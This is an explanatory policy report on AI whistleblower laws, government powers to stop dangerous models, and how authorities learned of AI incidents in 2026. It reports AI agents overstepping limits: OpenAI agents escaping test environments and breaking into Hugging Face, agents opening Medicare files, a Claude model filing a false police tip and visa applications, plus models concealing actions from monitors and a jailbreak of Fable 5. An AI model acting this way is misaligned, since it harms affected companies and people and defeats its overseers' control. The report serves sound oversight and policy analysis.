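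LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says that workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back with double the pay they had lost. The bill offers no reward for a successful report. Accounts differ on whether it covers contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

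In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Senator Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 organisations backing the bill, but the bill has stayed in committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work before* (2026) reports that members of both parties blocked bills on many subjects that week by objecting. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

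The whistleblower bill's best chance in this Congress was probably the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating on 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. If the protections don't become law before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most of the whistleblower bill's Democratic co-sponsors would then be in the majority, and the support of some Republicans could help it reach 60 votes in the Senate. The Great American AI Act, the House draft from the summer, also contains whistleblower protections.

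States could act first, but the White House has opposed at least one attempt. A Utah bill with many provisions would have let AI whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Can they go public? |
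|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Not expressly |
| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of any law | Not expressly |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Most people with a work connection, and their relatives | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | Yes, if authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
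| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | AI workers, probably including contractors | Violations, security weaknesses and unaddressed dangers | No |

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

A right to sue helps only after something has gone wrong, so an employee deciding whether to report would also want to know how often that happens. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case and recorded 58 facts about it from interviews, news reports and academic work, without relying on Wikipedia.

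| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career barely changed | 23–40% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The figures are given as ranges because some information is missing. The sources showed that 17 of the 30 people faced retaliation and were unclear about three more, so the true figure is between 17 and 20. Four people, three of whom worked for private companies, received death threats. Some people benefited, however. Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million as her part of the settlement and became a well-known campaigner.

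Most people in the sample had a lot to lose. Their average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and about four in five of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and a similar share feared retaliation. These people reported anyway, and the study provides much less evidence about those who had the same doubts and stayed silent.

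Half the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 25 of the 30 had gone outside. This is probably the most useful finding for AI companies. Beri and Baker note that an earlier study found the same pattern. It suggests that many people go to a regulator or a journalist because nobody inside gave them a satisfactory answer. If so, a developer that wants to keep its problems private has a selfish reason to investigate complaints properly.

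In four-fifths of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and in the 19 of those with a known end date it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years because a few cases lasted much longer, including one of 38 years. These figures measure the total length of the wrongdoing, not the delay between a report and a response. But at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, so slow reporting can't explain all of that time. Three years is less tolerable for a dangerous AI model than for an accounting fraud, because a developer could train the model, release it and withdraw it from use in that time.

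### Why nobody knows how often reports succeed

Beri and Baker's study can't show how often whistleblowing works, and they don't claim that it can. Their sample contains only cases they count as successful, because failed reports rarely become famous. A list of 30 famous successes would look the same whether 900 out of 1,000 reports had succeeded or only 50.

Fame could also distort the figures on retaliation. Journalists like to write about whistleblowers who have lost everything, which would make retaliation look more common than it is. But a company that silences an employee early may keep her case from being recorded, which would make it look rarer. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided part of this problem in 2010 by starting from 216 alleged frauds at large American companies instead of from well-known whistleblowers. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower,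 that person was fired, left under pressure or had significantly different duties afterwards. So the high rate in Beri and Baker's sample probably isn't due only to fame, although the economists could study only frauds that had come to light.

Calculating a success rate requires a count of all reports, including those that produced no result. The SEC publishes something close to such a count. Beri and Baker cite its figures for the 2024 financial year, when it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one recipient for every 530 tips. Two people submitted more than 14,000 of the tips, and excluding those tips brings the ratio closer to one in 230.

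The true rate of useful tips is likely to be higher than either ratio suggests, but nobody outside the SEC can say by how much. The SEC pays an award only if penalties exceed $1 million, so a tip that leads to a smaller penalty or persuades a company to correct its accounts earns no award. Awards also often come years after the tip, so most of the 47 people probably sent their tips in earlier years. Beri and Baker credit the programme with recovering more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

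The SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 staff, according to critics whom Beri and Baker cite. At 2024's volume, each staff member would have to handle between 500 and 830 tips a year. An AI office with the same ratio could easily miss a careful report about a deceptive model among hundreds of complaints about rude chatbots.

Data on retaliation claims show whether the law protects people after they report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, handles these claims under many federal laws. One is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found in 2007 that employees had won only 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided under the act in its first three years. That figure excludes settlements, which may have given some employees money or a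 good reference. OSHA still upholds few complaints, and many more end in a settlement.

Some of the complaints must have been weak, so a low win rate doesn't prove that OSHA was unfair. But Moberly found that many employees lost on legal technicalities, such as missing the 90-day deadline for filing. Grassley's bill would send AI workers' complaints to the Labor Department too, so its details could matter as much as its broad promises. According to The Legal 500, the bill would give workers six years to file, which would make missed deadlines much rarer. It would also let a worker take her case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days.

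Even complete data from the SEC and OSHA would not show whether reports about dangerous AI systems work. The SEC can count penalties, but a report about a dangerous model succeeds when someone fixes the model before it causes harm. This might leave no public record, particularly if the developer fixed it quietly and denied there had been a problem.

### Harry Markopolos and the Madoff fraud

The best-known correct report to fail was about Bernard Madoff, a New York financier who ran the largest Ponzi scheme in history, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. In 1999 Harry Markopolos, who designed investment products at a rival firm in Boston, tried to reproduce Madoff's unusually steady returns and concluded that they were impossible. Among other problems, the strategy Madoff said he used would have needed more stock options than existed on the exchange where he claimed to trade.

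Markopolos took his analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and got no result. He sent a new version in 2001, which Boston forwarded to New York, where an official decided within about a day not to pursue it. In 2005 he submitted a much longer document titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed around 30 warning signs, and the New York office opened an investigation. Its staff caught Madoff contradicting himself, and he gave them the number of his account at the central depository that records who owns shares. Madoff later said he had expected this to expose him. But the investigators never asked the depository about his trades, and they closed the case without finding the fraud.

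Madoff confessed to his sons in December 2008, when the financial crisis led investors to ask for more money than he had. The sons told the authorities, who arrested him the next day. By then, investors had lost nearly $20 billion of the money they had put in.

The SEC's inspector general published a long investigation of these failures in 2009. The agency had received detailed complaints from several people and had the legal power to demand records, but its staff didn't understand the strategy well enough to see that Markopolos was right. Some of them also distrusted him because he was a competitor who might be hoping for a reward. Beri and Baker lend this suspicion some support, since his is the only case in their sample in which money may have been the sole motive. But his arithmetic was correct whatever his motive, and an official could have tested it with one request to the depository.

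That request has an equivalent in AI. A developer can explain away its own test logs, as Madoff explained away his returns, but other organisations hold independent records. A cloud company knows how much computing power a training run used, and an outside evaluator may have kept its own results. An employee who tells an official where to find such records lets him check her claim without trusting her or her managers.

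Madoff's case is no more representative than the famous successes, and the SEC has changed since then. Congress created the agency's whistleblower programme in 2010, partly because of this failure. Still, the case shows that a correct, detailed and repeated warning can fail for more than eight years at an agency with ample legal power. The word "successful" also fits Beri and Baker's sample only loosely, because the sample includes Markopolos, and Madoff's fraud ended for reasons that had little to do with Markopolos's warnings.

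### Advice before a formal report

Many insiders become worried long before they can make a case. They may not know whether a strange test result means that a model is deceiving people or that the test is badly designed, or whether their concern meets any legal threshold. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, asked for a way to discuss such concerns confidentially with experts before deciding whether to report them formally. In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an AI safety hotline, where an employee could describe a problem to someone with technical knowledge and get an opinion on whether to take it further.

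Beri and Baker recommend something similar within government. The AI whistleblower office they propose could include an advice body that tells people whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule. They also argue that this advice would help because distressed whistleblowers may choose the wrong recipient or reveal their identity unnecessarily. Many of the whistleblowers they studied seemed highly distressed, and in an earlier study of 26 people who reported drug companies, half described stress-related health problems.

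Asking for advice can itself break a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53 doesn't mention private hotlines. A lawyer can listen in confidence, but few lawyers can interpret a language model's internal reasoning. One solution is to leave confidential facts out of the question. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Karl Koch helped to found, launched Third Opinion, a service that puts such questions from insiders to independent experts. An insider can ask whether a certain kind of behaviour would be alarming in general, without naming the company or the model. The answer is less precise because the expert can't see the logs.

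A government adviser could examine the logs, but one who hears that a model may be about to cause serious harm can hardly treat the conversation as private advice and do nothing. If he must pass the warning on, the employee has in effect made a report before deciding to. Congress could let advisers act on an imminent danger while keeping the caller's identity secret, roughly as doctors in many places may break confidentiality to protect someone's life. Callers would need to know that rule before they started talking.

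Psst.org, which Senator Grassley's office lists among the bill's supporters, lets technology workers deposit an account of their concerns in an encrypted digital safe. Its lawyers can then look for others who have reported the same thing, which helps insiders find out whether they are alone. A company finds it easier to dismiss one unhappy researcher than five people from different teams who noticed the same behaviour. It also has more trouble working out who spoke when there are five possible sources.

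Confidential advice would help just as much when the worry is mistaken. An expert who has seen the same odd result in a dozen harmless models could tell the employee so in one conversation, before she risks her job or an investigator spends a week on her report.

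## Can any authority stop a dangerous AI system?

Governments can stop some dangerous AI systems, but no authority in the EU, California or the US federal government has clear legal power to halt the training of an unreleased model. The European Commission can require a developer to take a model off the EU market, although it had not done so by early December 2026. In June the US government forced two models out of public use worldwide within hours, under an export law that Congress had not written for that purpose. California can fine a developer, and its courts might be able to impose stronger measures.

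An authority that receives a report might want to demand information about the model, fine its developer, block its release, withdraw it after release, or halt its training and internal use. If an employee reports a model that managers intend to keep training, only the power to halt would address the danger directly. A fine would still let the company decide what happens to the model. Blocking the release would protect customers, but the model could still break out of a test while the company used it internally.

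| Power | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Commission, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. In use since August 2026 | Attorney General, by subpoena under the Government Code. No reported use on a frontier model | FTC, section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Used in 2025 on chatbots and children |
| Fine | Commission, Article 101. Not used | Attorney General, through a court, under SB 53 (section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code). No reported use | Commerce Department, for breaches of export rules, under the Export Control Reform Act. No reported use over an AI model |
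| Block a release | Commission, arguably, under Article 93. Not used | No express power | No express power. The White House made informal requests in 2026 |
| Withdraw a released model | Commission, Article 93. Not used | No express power | Commerce Department, under disputed export powers. Used in June 2026 |
| Halt training or internal use | No express power | No express power | No express power, though the June order barred foreign staff from two models |

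"No express power" means that no law clearly grants the power, although lawyers might find an argument for it elsewhere. The bottom row is the weakest because legislators mostly wrote these laws about products, and a model in training is not yet a product. The federal government has also given up one power it had used. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make developers report on the training of their largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

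### How the European Commission could restrict a model

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a sequence of increasing severity:

1. The Commission requests documents and information under Article 91.
2. If these are not enough, or if the Commission's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office evaluates the model itself under Article 92. It can ask for the source code and appoint outside experts.
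3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.
4. The Commission requests measures under Article 93, up to and including withdrawal of the model.
5. The Commission fines a developer that refuses.

In an emergency the Commission could probably skip some of these steps. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. A developer would object that the harsher measure can't require less evidence than the milder one, and a court might well agree. The dialogue is optional. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond to a planned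 measure, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

So far, the Commission has publicly taken only the first step, which is to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A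 spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Four months without a decision is normal for the Commission. Christoph notes that it opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers in 2023, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer people for the work. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Draft rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, or up to ten if it kept investigating (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), and a developer could release and retire several models in that time.

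An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the AI Act to unreleased models during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the employee's evidence would give the Commission grounds to intervene only after the model had escaped. Bloomberg's sources mentioned a broader theory, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If EU judges accepted that theory, the Commission could question a developer's precautions before the next escape, but it would still lack an express power to stop the training.

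### What a Californian court could order

SB 53 gives the Attorney General one remedy, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to missed incident reports, false statements about catastrophic risk, and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. If the employee's managers skipped a test the company had promised in its framework, the state could seek a penalty, but the company could pay it and keep training the system.

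The law doesn't mention court orders to stop a model. This omission looks deliberate, because an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General ask for such orders and required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

Older California laws may fill part of the gap. The state's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice, and its remedies are normally available in addition to those in other laws. The Attorney General could argue that breaking SB 53 is such a practice. A judge who agreed would probably order the developer to run the missing test, and might forbid it to use the model until it had. The developer would argue that the legislature chose fines as the only remedy.

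The state can also sue to end a public nuisance. However, judges seldom act against a harm that has not happened unless it is very likely, and a high likelihood of losing control of an AI system would be hard to prove. In a declared emergency, the governor can commandeer private property, but that power exists for disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and using it on a data centre would be new. No one has tested any of these routes on a frontier model.

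### The request over Mythos

The US government intervened three times in the first half of 2026. By the start of May, the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials were apparently worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

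The White House had no specific authority to block a release, and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but it would have risked worsening its poor relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that made the arrangement slightly more formal. It asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. Ten days later the administration used compulsion instead.

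### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second intervention began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify cutting off everyone's access.

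At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those it employed. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. According to the Washington think tank CEPA, the shutdown came less than 24 hours after Amazon's complaint.

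According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Outsiders could not settle the question because the government did not publish its evidence.

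White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could give one. Two weeks of negotiation produced a smaller concession. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments.

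The episode lasted 18 days and is a rare case of a report leading a government to stop a model. But the person who reported the flaw ran a company that is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. He could speak directly to a cabinet member, while the employee would have to start with a hotline.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic controls were still in force, the White House told OpenAI not to release its new GPT-5.6 models to the public yet. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, made the decision because of similar fears about hacking. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

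OpenAI had not planned these limits, according to Lau and colleagues. The request had no more statutory backing than the one over Mythos, but by then OpenAI had seen what happened to a company that refused. Hashim notes that the delay also gave officials time to finish their own testing system. The government was therefore deciding who could use a model before it had settled how to judge its safety.

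### Was the export order lawful?

US export law also covers some transfers inside the country. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States "exports" it to that person's country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor exports to China. No earlier letter had covered as many people as the Anthropic directive, and Rozenshtein says that export controls had never governed access to an AI model.

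The dispute is over whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department explained that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it. The letter to Anthropic also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to citizens of every foreign country.

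The government had arguments too. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Foreign companies can also train their own models on a model's answers to many thousands of questions, a method called distillation, so access may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. Rozenshtein adds that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models without naming any dangerous answers.

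The critics have the better argument about ordinary users. The government's claim was strongest for the model weights, but an order covering only the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and left the public service running. Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left the legal question open.

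Even if the order was lawful, a similar one might work less well next time. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that checked passports could have kept serving US citizens, and a team of US citizens could have gone on training the next model.

### Two bills that would create standing powers

Two U.S. House of Representatives bills from July 2026 would give a cabinet secretary explicit power to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares the emergency powers in the two bills.

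| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| When | After an incident has occurred | When a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| What the order can stop | Running the model and users' access to it. The bill does not mention training | Development, release and internal use |
| How long it lasts | No fixed limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
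| How the developer can challenge it | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or an appeal to a federal court within 60 days | A hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The Kill Switch Act would also require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can" cause catastrophic harm, but the secretary would have to determine that an incident had already happened. Some listed incidents involve great harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but others involve no harm, such as a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring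 mechanism, which is almost exactly what the employee suspects.

The bill might still not apply to her case. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and she saw the behaviour in a test. The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem. OpenAI could say it happened during a test, and the government could answer that the test ended when the models got out. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others. If a developer kept its most dangerous model for internal use, as some insiders suggested to Axios, it could argue that the shutdown power didn't apply to that model.

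The FRONTIER Act would help her more because it covers development and internal use and doesn't require an incident. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless he made new ones. The order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

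The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a way for warnings to reach the secretary. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor with access to their unredacted records. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The auditor could check the employee's claim against the logs, which most officials could not do.

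Congress had passed neither bill by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has been rewriting it since. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration considered an independent regulator modelled on the industry-funded, industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

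### Would such powers invite abuse or error?

Opponents of making this power permanent can cite the June order as their main evidence. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court over the label. It reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A company that had offended the government would have good reason to fear such a permanent power, though none of this proves that officials acted out of spite.

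Officials could also make honest mistakes. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model has vulnerabilities, as all software does, and that developers routinely patch them. It quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked Fable only what ordinary defenders would ask. If she was right, the order took a useful tool from those defenders. CEPA adds that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

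The reply is that the government has shown it will act without a statute, so refusing to write one leaves that power in place without the limits a statute could set. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. Several critics of the June order agree, including Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Days before the order, Amodei himself had argued that governments should be able to block a model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

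This reply is a persuasive case for some statute, but the FRONTIER Act would leave a lot of room for abuse. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could cover a risk that exists now even if the catastrophe itself is far off. Almost any model with a material chance of causing a disaster one day would arguably qualify. The secretary would have to consult his department's AI security chief but could overrule her. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims, and the order could last 45 days, compared with 18 for the June order that critics considered a scandal.

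To prevent a repeat of June, the bill would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. However, an official could avoid that clause by giving a different reason. Commerce might call a jailbreak a threat to national security, without claiming that it could kill more than 50 people, and use export law again.

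A better version would let a judge review a provisional order within days and require an outside technical finding unless there was no time to get one. Both changes would shorten mistaken orders. Officials could still issue them, and a developer could lose customers even in a week. But a company can recover from a week's lost business, and the alternative is to risk an irreversible catastrophe that an official had the evidence to prevent.

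### Models whose weights are public

All these powers depend on somebody controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model won't remove those copies. An authority could tell hosting sites to remove the files and large cloud companies to stop running them. This would reduce use of a very large model, which needs expensive hardware, but people who already had the files and the hardware could keep running it.

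For these models, the power to block a release therefore matters far more than the power to withdraw one. The FRONTIER Act treats making a model available for copying as deployment, so the secretary could forbid a developer from publishing weights. After publication, the order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it, but not a stranger who had downloaded the files independently. The Kill Switch Act exempts entities that use a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. Lieu seems to have other models in mind, since he justified the bill in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026) by pointing to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models".

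Export law may be even less useful. Harvard Law Review notes that export regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This could encourage the developer of a dangerous model to publish it, since publication could weaken the government's claim over it. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. But the European Commission can't recall a file from a private computer either.

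Lau and colleagues report that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration in July to preserve access to open models, arguing that restrictions would concentrate power among a few developers and hurt small businesses. Nvidia also pointed out that Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, to contain the attack by OpenAI's models. That is a real benefit of having capable open models, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban and wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing before publication makes sense because that is an authority's last chance to prevent a mistake.

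### Developers in other countries

A government can usually keep a foreign model out of its own market more easily than it can shut the model down. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, and the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies. If one of them refused to answer, the Commission could fine it and restrict its model in Europe. But the Commission might have trouble collecting the fine from a company with no European assets, and people elsewhere could go on using the model. The same limit applies to American developers, and acting against them is also politically harder because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies.

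The United States has firmer authority over imported software than over models that its own companies run at home. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can ban technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. In 2024 it used this power to ban the sale of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company. It could do the same to a Chinese AI service. Neither that power nor an order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to a training run in Shanghai by a company with no American business.

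The US government can make such a run harder by restricting the chips it needs. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Chip controls work slowly and affect a whole country's industry, so they are a poor response to a warning about one model. They also do nothing about chips a developer already has.

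Only the Chinese government could order a Chinese developer to stop training. It already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Those assessments have focused on political content and social stability, and nobody outside China can assume that a warning about loss of control would trigger one. An American insider who learned of a dangerous model in China could tell the US government, which would have to persuade Beijing. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither can use it to order the other to act.

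## How did authorities learn of the AI incidents of 2026, and what did they do?

Authorities heard about the main AI incidents of 2026 from the developers or from public announcements, often months after the event. As far as the public record shows, no authority first learned of any of these incidents from an employee. Officials opened inquiries and proposed new laws, but the companies decided when to pause and resume training.

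### How long the news took to arrive

The table covers four sets of break-ins and two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. Where the date of any private notice to an authority is unclear, the table gives the date of the public announcement, because officials could read about the incident from then on. The last column counts from the earliest day the incident could have begun.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | Where the news came from | When the public knew | Days until an authority knew |
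|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three companies' systems | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | Anthropic's announcement | 30 July | At most 120 |
| A Gemini model enters three companies' systems | May | By September | By September | Public confirmation | September | At most 152 |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | OpenAI's email | 24 September | 84 |
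| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | About 20 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role | At most 5 |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Anthropic's notice | October | 81 |
| A Claude model submits visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Anthropic's notice | By 9 October | At most 161 |

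As with the Philadelphia tip, most of the delay in the Medicare case came before the developer noticed anything, with OpenAI taking 54 of the 84 days to find the breach. If California's 15-day limit had applied, the Australian government would have known by day 69. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have known by day 57. A developer that checked its agents' activity every week would save more time than either rule.

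### Hugging Face found the intruder first

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the company detected it. Its security staff stopped the agents, and the company announced the attack three days after it ended, without knowing whose agents they were.

OpenAI didn't know either that its models were responsible, although its security team had noticed unusual activity on its own network. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, says the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

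In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described working with Hugging Face and the maker of software in which the models had found flaws. Later updates added outside security advisers and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. The post doesn't mention telling a public authority. OpenAI may have told one in confidence, but it presented the break-in as a matter for the companies involved.

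Some observers praised OpenAI for being frank, but Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, argued in Common Dreams that "we cannot rely on hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information" and that the government needs to see what the companies are building. The timeline supports his argument, because even a company that wants to be open can't disclose something it hasn't noticed.

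The full extent of the attack took longer to come out. On 28 July OpenAI said its models had also used four accounts on other online services during the attack. According to Lau and colleagues, Reuters later reported that a customer of Modal, another technology company, had also been a victim.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. In it, the company admitted that it had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the Hugging Face attack. A warning to a regulator would have been most useful in those two months.

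METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period was sensible for explaining the attack, but it excluded May and June, when somebody could still have prevented it. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have chosen which dates to examine.

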